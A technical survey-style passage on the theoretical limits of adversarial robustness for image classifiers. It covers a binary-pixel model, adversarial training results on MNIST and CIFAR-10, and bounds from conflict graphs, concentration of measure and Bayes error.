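Gaussian noise is a poor model of scanned digits. Most pixels in MNIST images are almost fully black or white, and a histogram of their values in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has peaks near 0 and 1. Schmidt and colleagues therefore studied a model with two-valued pixels as well as their Gaussian one. Shaeiri and colleagues derived the optimal robust classifier for a slightly more general version of the two-valued model.

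The Bernoulli model has two equally likely classes, + and −, each with a template of d pixels whose values are +1 or −1. Each pixel of an image independently takes the value in its class's template with probability 1/2 + t and the opposite value with probability 1/2 − t. At t = 0 the images are pure noise, and at t = 1/2 they are exact copies of the templates. Schmidt and colleagues made the two templates exact opposites, while Shaeiri and colleagues let them agree on some pixels.

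### Only the pixels that differ matter

Where the templates agree, a pixel's value is equally likely under both classes, so it carries no information about the label. Let k be the number of pixels on which the templates differ, and let m be the number of these k pixels on which an image departs from the + template. Such a departure is a match with the − template, so

Pr(x | +) / Pr(x | −) = ( (1/2 + t) / (1/2 − t) )^(k − 2m)

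The Bayes classifier picks the nearer template, answering + when m is below k/2 and − when it is above. At m = k/2 both answers are equally good.

With k = 50 and t = 0.3, each pixel matches its template with probability 0.8. A + image has m around 10 and a − image has m around 40, both with a standard deviation of 2.8. The Bayes classifier can err only if noise flips at least 25 of the 50 pixels, and its error rate is about 1.3 in a million.

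### Rounding defeats an ℓ∞ attacker, up to a point

Suppose the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, with ε < 1. Each pixel starts at +1 or −1 and keeps its sign under the attack, so rounding each pixel to its sign recovers the original image. A classifier that rounds and then applies the Bayes rule therefore has the same accuracy with and without the attack. No classifier can have a robust accuracy higher than the Bayes accuracy, so this one is optimal.

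At ε = 1 the attacker can set every pixel to 0, which makes all images identical and lowers the ceiling to 1/2. On the usual scale, where pixels run from 0 to 1, distances are half as large, so the drop comes at ε = 0.5, when the attacker can turn every image a uniform grey. The Gaussian ceiling instead declines smoothly and reaches chance when ε is half the distance between the means.

The conflict graph gives the same answer. Any two different binary images are exactly 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so no two images conflict when ε < 1, and every two images with different labels conflict when ε ≥ 1. This argument holds for any distribution on images whose pixels are all ±1, with any number of classes, even if the pixels are not independent.

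The rounding step is essential. A linear classifier that adds up the k pixels, each multiplied by the + template's value, gives + images an average score of 2kt, which is 30 in the example. The attacker can lower that score by kε, so once ε exceeds 2t = 0.6, the attacker fools this classifier on most images, although the ceiling is still almost 100%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small robust error once ε exceeds 3t. With rounding, if t is not too small for the number of pixels, a learner can use a single labelled example as its template and have a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

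They also tested the idea on real images by replacing the first layer of a small network with a fixed thresholding layer. On MNIST, the network then needed far fewer training examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, it came close to the best robust accuracy of the time even when trained without attacked images. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take the full range of values, the same layer made no noticeable difference.

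### Flipping pixels

An ℓ0 attacker can change a pixel completely, so rounding is no help. Let ε now be the number of pixels that the attacker may flip. (Letting the attacker set them to grey as well would not lower the ceiling, because two images conflict in either case when they differ in at most 2ε pixels.)

The optimal robust classifier answers + when m ≤ s, for some threshold s. To find its error, let F(j) be the probability that at most j of the k pixels match the image's own template:

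F(j) = the sum over i from 0 to j of C(k, i) (1/2 + t)^i (1/2 − t)^(k − i)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i pixels out of k. On a − image, m counts the matches with its own template. The attacker can lower m by ε, and wins if there are at most s + ε matches. On a + image there are k − m matches, and the attacker wins by raising m to s + 1, which is possible if there are at most k − s − 1 + ε of them. Each class has probability 1/2, so

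robust error = ½ F(s + ε) + ½ F(k − s − 1 + ε)

This holds for s from 0 to k − 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 1/2, and the best of all these options gives the ceiling.

For k = 50 and t = 0.3, the best threshold is in the middle, at 24 or 25, until guessing becomes better:

| Flipped pixels | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.06% |
| 8 | 1.0% |
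| 10 | 4.6% |
| 12 | 14.8% |
| 14 | 35.3% |
| 15 | 48.6% |
| 16 or more | 50% |

The collapse happens at about kt = 15 flips. The mean values of m in the two classes are 2kt apart, and the attacker can move each mean ε towards the other, so they meet at ε = kt. The collapse is more sudden for larger k, because the gap between the means grows in proportion to k, while the spread of m grows only in proportion to √k.

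The same conflicts arise under an ℓ2 attack, but at different values of ε. Two binary images that differ in D pixels are 2√D apart, so they conflict when D ≤ ε², compared with D ≤ 2ε when the attacker can flip ε pixels. The ceiling on robust accuracy therefore falls to chance at about ε = √(2kt), which is 5.5 in the example, or 2.7 with pixels on the 0–1 scale.

### The symmetry assumption

To prove that a threshold is optimal, Shaeiri and colleagues assume that the optimal robust classifier gives the same label to all images with the same m. They call this reasonable because the problem is symmetric, but symmetry alone does not justify the assumption. A pentagon with five different labels looks the same after a rotation and a renaming of the labels, yet every optimal deterministic classifier protects only two of its corners.

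With two classes, the assumption does not lower the best achievable robustness. To prove this, we start with any optimal classifier and record each of the k pixels as a match or a mismatch with the + template. We then average the classifier's answers over all reorderings of these k records and over random values of the other pixels. Reordering changes neither the probability of an image nor the number of flips between two images, so the average is a randomised classifier that is at least as robust, and its answer depends only on m. By the threshold argument for two classes, a suitable cut-off on its probability of + gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust and also depends only on m.

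We still need to rule out a classifier that answers − on some stretch of values of m and + on a later one. If the − stretch lies at or below k/2, we relabel it +. Every value of m in it is at least as likely under +, so the robust accuracy does not fall. If the − stretch extends above k/2, the later + stretch lies above k/2, and we relabel that one − instead. Each step removes a stretch, so we end with at most one switch, from + to −.

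### Training beyond ε = 0.35

A classifier for images with exactly two pixel values can therefore, in principle, be robust up to ε = 0.5. Shaeiri and colleagues began by asking why their training on MNIST stalled at about ε = 0.35. They used adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the network to label the attacked images correctly. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps that increase the network's loss and pulls the image back into the perturbation ball whenever it leaves.

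Above 0.35 the loss hardly moved, even on the training images. Changing the optimiser, the batch size, the random starting weights, the settings of the attack or the network itself did not help. What did help was a different starting point. They took a network trained for 30 passes through the data at ε = 0.3 and continued for just 5 passes at 0.4. A network first trained on unattacked images was no use as a start. In a variant, they began at ε = 0 and raised it by 0.01 after every pass. The test accuracies, under a PGD attack of 200 steps, were:

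| Training on MNIST | No attack | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| At 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Raised gradually from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

The paper acknowledges that the 15% is a weak baseline, since networks aren't expected to resist larger attacks than they trained on. The new network also did better against an ℓ2 attack with ε = 5, scoring about 60% compared with 30%.

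Shaeiri and colleagues explain the stall by the shape of the loss, which they computed along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. For large ε, the loss was not convex when training started from random weights, so gradient steps could get stuck, but it was nearly convex when training started from a network that was already robust. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) give a similar explanation in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They prove that for a linear classifier with enough perturbation, the loss has a minimum where all weights are zero, so training ends with a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. In neural networks, they measured small gradients near the random start when ε was large. Training at a constant ε of 0.4 worked on MNIST, but raising ε gradually gave lower errors and depended less on the learning rate.

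### The network that should not exist

Shaeiri and colleagues also continued training to ε = 0.5, and the resulting network seemed to have a robust accuracy of 80%. This is impossible because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, which is correct for at most about 11% of the test set.

They knew this and looked for the fault in the attack. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps cut the accuracy from 80% to 30%. Using the actual gradient instead of only its sign, with 2,000 steps, cut it to between 14% and 20%. This is still above the limit set by the grey square, so even the strongest attack they tried missed some successful perturbations. The first network had learned to defeat one particular weak attack. When they repeated the training with a more careful attack, the accuracy at 0.5 was only 30%, and the training loss was 1.2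 instead of 0.6.

The same stronger attacks did not lower the accuracy of the network trained at 0.4, which is the main evidence that its 90% is real. The paper's twelve other checks, including random restarts, 100 million random perturbations per image and attacks that do not use gradients, are less convincing because the network trained at 0.5 passed them too.

Liu and colleagues' results give a better idea of how much PGD may miss. Their MNIST networks for ε = 0.4, trained with a gradually increasing ε, had an error of 8.5% to 8.8% under 100 steps of PGD. The error was about 17% under Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. PGD could well have missed enough adversarial examples to make the 90% accuracy that Shaeiri and colleagues report several points too high.

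### What others achieved on MNIST

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, while certified training provides a guaranteed lower bound. One method, interval bound propagation, takes the range of values that each pixel can have under an attack of a given size and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each output. If the correct label's lowest possible score in these ranges is above every other label's highest, no attack of that size can succeed.

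Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined this method with a tighter bound and raised ε gradually during training. The guaranteed accuracy was 93.0% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, their best network had a guaranteed accuracy of 87.9%, and 90.5% under PGD. So a year before Shaeiri and colleagues reported 90%, a network already had about the same accuracy under PGD, and nearly all of that accuracy was guaranteed.

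Smaller perturbations leave little room for improvement. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports a guaranteed accuracy of 98.25% at ε = 0.1 for networks with 98.86% accuracy without an attack.

### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 150 passes at ε = 8/255 and then for 5 passes at a larger ε:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
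|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| At 8/255, then at 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| At 8/255, then at 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising ε gradually from 0 failed here. The step to 16/255 is a real gain, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points. At 32/255 the network beats the 10% accuracy of guessing, but it misclassifies two thirds of the unaltered images.

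Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained directly at 16/255 with the standard method and got 65% accuracy without an attack and 27% under a strong one. The network and the attack were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a special start matters less at this size than on MNIST at 0.4. Addepalli and colleagues consider 32/255 irrelevant in practice, because changes of that size often turn the picture into something that people would label differently. The Bernoulli model does not apply to these results, since rounding the pixels of a colour photograph destroys much of the picture.

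### How well the model fits real digits

The ℓ∞ result requires only that each pixel take one of two values, which is nearly true of MNIST. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* reports that rounding the images hardly affects a network's accuracy. But the strokes have grey edges, and against a classifier that rounds at 1/2, an ℓ∞ attacker can flip any pixel whose value is within ε of 1/2. At ε = 0.1 these are the pixels between 0.4 and 0.6, and at ε = 0.4 they are those between 0.1 and 0.9. On real digits, an ℓ∞ attack therefore amounts to flipping grey pixels, and the ceiling on robust accuracy can start to fall well before ε reaches 0.5, by an amount that has to be measured on the images.

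Correlation between pixels matters for the ℓ0 result. Ink comes in strokes, so neighbouring pixels tend to match the template or miss it together. Suppose the 50 pixels of the example form ten groups of five, and either all five pixels in a group match the template or none do. Each pixel still matches with probability 0.8, but the lowest possible error is now 2.0% without an attack, 7.7% with five flips and 22% with ten, compared with 4.6% for ten flips when the pixels are independent. The best possible accuracy still falls to chance at about 15 flips, but it declines much earlier. Real digits also have more than one template each. For example, people write a 7 with or without a bar.

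A more basic difficulty is that the model does not account for how an image looks to a person. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits within a fixed ε and asked 40 people to label them. They counted a label as changed when at least 70% agreed on a new digit. An automatic method changed the labels of 21% of the images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. When one of the researchers edited the images by hand at ε = 0.4, 88% of the labels changed. For ℓ0 changes, the automatic method changed the labels of 55 of 100 images, typically by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels.

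The certified network of Zhang and colleagues agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-made images. Its guarantee is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the old label, even when people now read a different digit. A classifier that rounds every pixel has the same fault, because an altered image that people read as a different digit can round to exactly the original image.

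Fixed-label accuracy can be this high at ε = 0.4 because of how MNIST was prepared. Tramèr and colleagues point out that its digits are centred, straightened and nearly binary, so even an unlimited sample of them might not contain the altered images. Some features therefore predict the label in this dataset but have little to do with the digit's shape. One is the number of pixels above 1/2, which helps identify an 8 and barely changes under an attack of size 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues also let the attacker rotate and shift the digits slightly, robust accuracy at large ε became harder to achieve, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often.

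## The best possible accuracy on image datasets

Unlike the Gaussian and binary-pixel models, photographs and scanned digits have no known formula for their distribution, so researchers treat a sample as if it were the whole distribution. Each of its n images gets probability 1/n, and every other image gets probability 0. The data are then a finite list of labelled points, and the conflict graph gives the exact maximum robust accuracy on that list. Determining what this maximum implies about images outside the list is much harder.

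### Two classes at a time

Bhagoji and colleagues did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the distances between all 4 million pairs of images from opposite classes, then used matching to find the lowest possible error. Other pairs of classes gave similar results.

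For comparison, Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks on attacked images. Without an attacker, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ2 attack with projected gradient descent, their error was above the lowest possible error on all three datasets, and the gap grew with ε, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged once ε reached 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The researchers think that by then a large share of the attacked images lay close to the boundary between the classes.

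An attacker needs a much larger ε on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible accuracy to 50%, and Bhagoji and colleagues infer that its classes are better separated. Yet training failed first on CIFAR-10. A colour photograph has 3,072 values and an MNIST digit has 784, most of them blank background, so two photographs are usually far apart whatever they show. The best possible accuracy depends on how far apart the sampled images are, which need not match how hard it is to tell the classes apart.

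Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the same calculation was almost useless. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lowest possible error was practically 0 until ε reached 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image the same grey. Two images conflict in this norm only if no pixel differs by more than 2ε. At ε = 0.4, one pixel that is black in one image and white in the other is enough to prevent a conflict, and a 3 and a 7 nearly always have such a pixel. The grey edges of the strokes could in principle lower the best possible accuracy well before ε = 0.5, but a sample of this size shows hardly any sign of it. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error stayed at 0 up to ε = 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness steps, while the defences of the time had reached at most ε = 0.1.

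### Three classes and ten

Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to more classes. Their three-class problems used the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST and the planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images per class. They trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output within the perturbation ball. On CIFAR-10, at an ε for which the lowest possible error was close to 0, the robust error on the training images never got much below 0.6. This is only slightly better than guessing, which gives an error of 0.67 on three equally common classes.

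They tried larger networks, which helped noticeably only at ε = 1, the smallest perturbation size in that test. They also tried training without the images that even the optimal classifier cannot protect, but this increased the error. At ε = 3, the error over all the training images was 0.64 with those images left out and 0.57 with them included.

For all ten classes and the full training sets, Dai and colleagues could only bound the optimum. Overlaps of three or more balls barely changed the bound, even at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, where they outnumbered conflicting pairs by about 100 to 1. Most of the unavoidable error came from a few pairs of classes. On MNIST these were 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. On CIFAR-10 the worst pair was birds and deer.

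Dai and colleagues also looked up the best networks with guaranteed robustness on a public leaderboard:

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Best certified network's error | Lowest possible error on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

The last row also covers the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, which changes each of an image's 3,072 values by at most ε = 8/255. The total change has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, which is less than 2, so the accuracy ceiling on the CIFAR-10 training set is 100% for this attack too.

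### What a sample misses

When no training images conflict, the nearest-point rule reaches the maximum robust accuracy of 100% on those images. But with distances measured pixel by pixel, the same rule labels fewer than half of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, even without an attacker. The gap that Dai and colleagues measured is therefore a failure to fit images the network has already seen, either because the network cannot represent a robust fit or because training does not find one. It is not evidence that a classifier could be robust on new photographs.

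A sample's ceiling is too high on average, as noted for two classes, and adding images can lower the average ceiling but not raise it. To see why, take the best classifier for a list of n + 1 images. Its accuracy on the full list is the average of its accuracies on the n + 1 shorter lists that each leave out one image, and its accuracy on each shorter list is at most that list's ceiling. So the ceiling of the full list is at most the average ceiling of the shorter lists. A low ceiling on a large sample is therefore informative, but a high one may only mean that the sample is too small.

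Dai and colleagues' figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show the effect. The full training set has about six times as many images as the smaller samples:

| ε (ℓ2) | Lowest error, 1,000 test images per class | Lowest error, 1,000 training images per class | Lowest error, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 21.8% | 22.8% | 25.9% |

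These numbers don't show where the error would settle with unlimited data, and for photographs it could take an enormous sample to find out. Where two classes overlap and images vary in D independent directions, the distance from an image to the nearest one of another class shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of images. If D were 25, for illustration, halving that distance would take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many images. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the average distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, and a conflict at ε = 1 requires a distance of at most 2.

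The best possible accuracy on a sample also doesn't reflect uncertainty about the labels. In Suggala and colleagues' example of two squares with 30% of the labels flipped at random, no classifier can be more than 70% accurate on the distribution, even without an attacker. But a sample hardly ever contains the same input twice, so at ε = 0 no two points conflict, and the best possible accuracy on the sample is 100%.

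### Concentration of measure

Several groups have tried to analyze the true distribution instead. One approach starts from concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions in which every set with a noticeable probability lies close to almost all inputs.

Its link to robustness takes one step. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and suppose an attack succeeds if it reaches E. (This is the definition that compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input.) The attacker then wins from every input within ε of E, so the robust error is the probability of the expanded set Eᵋ. Define

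h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of Eᵋ, over all sets E with probability at least α

A classifier with ordinary error α then has a robust error of at least h(α, ε). For a standard Gaussian, half-spaces expand the least among sets of equal probability, so h doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. If α = 1%, the robust error is at least 50% at ε = 2.33 and at least 99% at ε = 4.65. These perturbations are small compared with the distance of a typical input from the centre, which is about 55 for 3,072 coordinates.

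Images need not behave like a Gaussian, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h from samples. They could not let E be any set, because tiny bubbles around 1% of the sampled images would contain almost none of the others even after expansion. The conflict graph fails for the same reason. They therefore searched only among simple sets. For ℓ∞ attacks they used everything outside T boxes, and for ℓ2 attacks a union of T balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as T grows, provided the sample has at least T⁴ images. They had no such proof for regions defined by a neural network, and the estimates from those regions did not carry over to new images.

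Their ℓ∞ search places the boxes around dense clusters of images and treats whatever is left over as the error region, since a region far from the clusters expands into few images. On test images, the regions they found expanded as follows:

| Dataset | Probability of the region | ε | Probability after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2% | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| MNIST | 1.2% | 0.3 | 7.2% |
| MNIST | 1.2% | 0.4 | 9.9% |
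| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 2/255 | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9% | 8/255 | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 16/255 | 28.8% |

For a fairer comparison with adversarially trained networks from 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with regions about as large as those networks' ordinary errors. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the region expanded to 8.3% of the images, and the network's robust error was 10.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 29.2% and 53.0%. They conclude that the MNIST network was close to the limit but that concentration cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10. The images looked even less concentrated under ℓ2 attacks, where a region with 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 images grew only to 5.83% at ε = 0.49.

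The CIFAR-10 conclusion is stronger than the MNIST one. Each figure is the expansion of one region, and another region of the same size may expand less, so 8.3% is not a lower bound on the error of every MNIST classifier with similar ordinary accuracy. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) looks for better regions among half-spaces, which are easy to expand because the boundary just shifts. The sample size is also a weakness. The CIFAR-10 search at 8/255 used 40 boxes, and 40⁴ is 2.56 million, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. At 16/255, the same region expanded to 19.8% of the training images but 28.8% of the test images.

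Another objection is that h does not depend on labels, so the region that expands least may be a set of images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to regions where the labels are uncertain enough on average. With fewer regions to choose from, the smallest expansion can only grow, so this method allows less robustness than the original one. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that these bounds also depend on the classifier's ordinary error, so they give no useful limit when some classifier makes no ordinary errors, which is nearly the case for 3s and 7s. The conflict graph still gives a bound in that case.

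### An impossibility theorem and its MNIST test

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes concentration and derives a limit for every imperfect classifier. The assumption is a transport inequality, which requires that moving a class's distribution a long way always makes it very different in the sense of relative entropy. Gaussian distributions satisfy it, and so do uniform distributions on spheres. If class k satisfies it with noise level σ and the classifier errs on a fraction e of that class, the critical size for a straight-line attack is

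ε* = σ √(2 ln(1/e))

When ε exceeds ε*, the robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)). For e = 1%, ε* is about 3σ, and the robust accuracy at ε = 2ε* is at most 1%.

For ℓ∞ attacks, Dohmatob wrongly divides ε* by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, which would make high-dimensional inputs extremely fragile. The division is valid only if an ℓ2 move of length ε changes no coordinate by more than ε/√d, but such a move can put all its length into one coordinate. Suppose a class is a standard Gaussian with 10,000 coordinates and the classifier errs only when x₁ exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The formula implies that an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to 0.061 fools the classifier on at least 99% of inputs. The attacker actually succeeds only when x₁ exceeds about 2.27, which happens for 1.2% of inputs.

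Dohmatob also tested the prediction on MNIST with a network that was 98% accurate without an attack. As ε grew, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack fell slowly at first, then abruptly to chance. Dohmatob suggests that MNIST may therefore be concentrated, but adds that a proper test would need many more experiments. The evidence is weak because the network had no defence, and networks trained on attacked digits keep over 90% accuracy at ε = 0.3. The experiment also did not measure σ for MNIST, so there was no predicted ε* to compare with the drop.

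The theorem also covers images that a generator produces from Gaussian noise, if a change in the noise never changes the image by more than L times as much. The noise level σ is then replaced by Lσ. But L can be very large for a trained generator, and the resulting limit applies only to generated images.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) shows that when an input's n coordinates are independent, an attacker can also find the harmful changes in polynomial time. If a classifier errs with probability α, the algorithm can turn all but a fraction δ of inputs into errors by changing on the order of √(n ln(1/(αδ))) coordinates. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so this result doesn't directly apply to image datasets.

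### Images with a known distribution

Because the distribution of real images is unknown, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, constructed realistic image datasets for which the Bayes classifier can be computed efficiently, so they could check whether it was robust. If it is, the best possible robust accuracy for that distribution must be high, since the optimal robust classifier is at least as robust. If it is not, we can't conclude anything about the best possible robust accuracy, as the two-point example at the start showed.

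Richardson and Weiss found that convolutional networks learned vulnerable classifiers even from datasets whose Bayes classifier was robust. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, an older method that compares each input with stored examples, consistently learned robust classifiers from the same data. They saw the same trend on real images. These results are good evidence that the networks and their training cause the vulnerability on the constructed datasets, but they are only suggestive for photographs, because a distribution simple enough for an exact calculation may lack the overlaps that make real classes hard to separate.

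### Bounds from Bayes error

The estimates so far are well above the accuracy of trained networks, but Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a much lower upper bound. They start from the uncertainty in the labels and argue that training for robustness amounts to classifying an altered distribution with a higher Bayes error. This can happen, for example, when an attacker moves each input to a random point in its perturbation ball. The classes then overlap more, and no classifier can have a robust error below the Bayes error of the resulting distribution. Zhang and Sun also account for how each class is distributed near its boundary. Their upper bound on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 67.49%. The best certified accuracy had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, both for ℓ∞ attacks of size 2/255, so the bound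 would leave less than five points to gain.

The estimates for CIFAR-10 cannot all describe the same limit:

| Source of the estimate | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts among the training images (Dai and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
| Concentration, for about 6% ordinary error (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 92% | 82% |
| Bayes error (Zhang and Sun) | 67% | – |

The lowest figure, 67.49%, looks too low as a limit on robust accuracy at 2/255. Some networks already reach 71% under strong attacks at 8/255, and a classifier that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. Attacks can miss some successful perturbations, so 71% may be too high, but the same networks should do better at 2/255. Bayes error limits every classifier, whether or not its robustness can be certified, so the limit should hold for these networks too. One likely cause of the discrepancy is that the calculation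 needs the label probabilities near the class boundaries, and 50,000 images with one label each give little information about them. An estimate that is too smooth makes the classes overlap more than they do. A small sample therefore lowers this kind of bound, whereas it raises the conflict-graph ceiling.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the same idea to a weaker requirement that lets a classifier be wrong on a small share of each perturbation ball, and derives the best decision rule under that requirement. The lower bound on this rule's error is the Bayes error for full robustness in a much smaller ball, so the limit on accuracy is much less severe.

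The 2026 work of Zhang, Peng and Yang on the unavoidable loss of accuracy from requiring robustness does not yet give a figure for an image dataset. To get one from their rates, someone would first have to estimate from the images how smooth the distribution is and how much probability lies near the boundary.

### A floor for the training loss

For networks trained with cross-entropy, the lowest possible robust cross-entropy is a more direct benchmark than the highest possible robust accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, from October 2025, shows how to compute it for a list of images by solving a finite convex problem. For the CIFAR-10 training set at ε = 8/255, the minimum is 0 because no two images with different labels can be perturbed into the same image. Changing the loss function does not account for images that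 are missing from the training set.

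## Which perturbation sizes are feasible

In the models with an exact formula, a single number gives the largest attack that any classifier can withstand. It is half the distance between the means for two equally likely Gaussian classes, and 0.5 for images whose pixels are all black or white. Image datasets have no such single number, because ε can be too large in three ways. Perturbed points of different classes may overlap, so that every classifier makes errors. The attacker may be able to turn a picture of a horse into something that people would call a deer. Or current training methods may fail even though a robust classifier exists. These problems can begin at very different values of ε, and their order changes from one dataset to another.

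### How far apart the classes are

For a list of labelled points, if ε is less than half the smallest distance between points of different classes, no two points conflict, so some classifier is robustly correct on all of them.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance in the ℓ∞ norm for four datasets. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet. They set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

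| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Half of that | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The usual ε is below half the smallest distance in every row. On CIFAR-10, perfect robust accuracy on the training images is possible for perturbations of up to 27 of the 255 brightness steps, more than three times the usual 8. On MNIST, ε = 0.3, another common choice, is also below half the smallest distance, but 0.4 is not.

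The rule is very strict because a single pair of images can determine the smallest distance between classes. One SVHN image appears twice with different labels, so this distance is 0 and the rule gives no guarantee. Removing 3 of the 73,257 images raises it to 0.094. For any ε below 0.047, half that distance, the highest possible robust accuracy on the full set is therefore at least 99.99%.

Yang and colleagues also proved that the robust classifier can be smooth. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and give each class a score equal to its distance from the input, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At a data point, the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. Each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so moving the input by r changes it by at most 1, and the correct class cannot end up with a higher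 score than another. They also built small networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that a network can represent such a classifier.

The proof uses the distance to every image a class can contain, but a learner has only the training images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from all the other classes and still be closer to one of them than to the examples of its own class. A nearest-neighbour rule then mislabels it even without an attack.

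The distance between classes does not determine how well training works, either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares three versions of MNIST, rescaled so that the distances between classes are the same in all three. Training reached a robust accuracy of 91.3% on smoothed digits, and 94.6% and 98.6% on the other two versions.

### One large change or many small ones

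All these distances depend on the norm. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each. One attacker turns a single black pixel white, and another changes all 3,072 values by 8/255:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Values changed (ℓ0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |

The two changes are practically the same size in straight-line distance, but the first is 32 times as large as the second in the ℓ∞ norm, and the second is 1,024 times as large as the first in the ℓ0 norm.

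Two photographs are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one pixel value differs strongly, as with the 3s and 7s of MNIST. Unrelated photographs nearly always differ this much in at least one value, which helps explain the large distances in the first table. These distances do not show that a person would find the pictures easy to tell apart.

In any norm, perturbations of the same size can change an image's meaning by different amounts. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, was invisible. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly and keeps its label under every change of that size will also label the pineapple a goldfinch.

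They also proved that no simple distance can avoid this. Suppose a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

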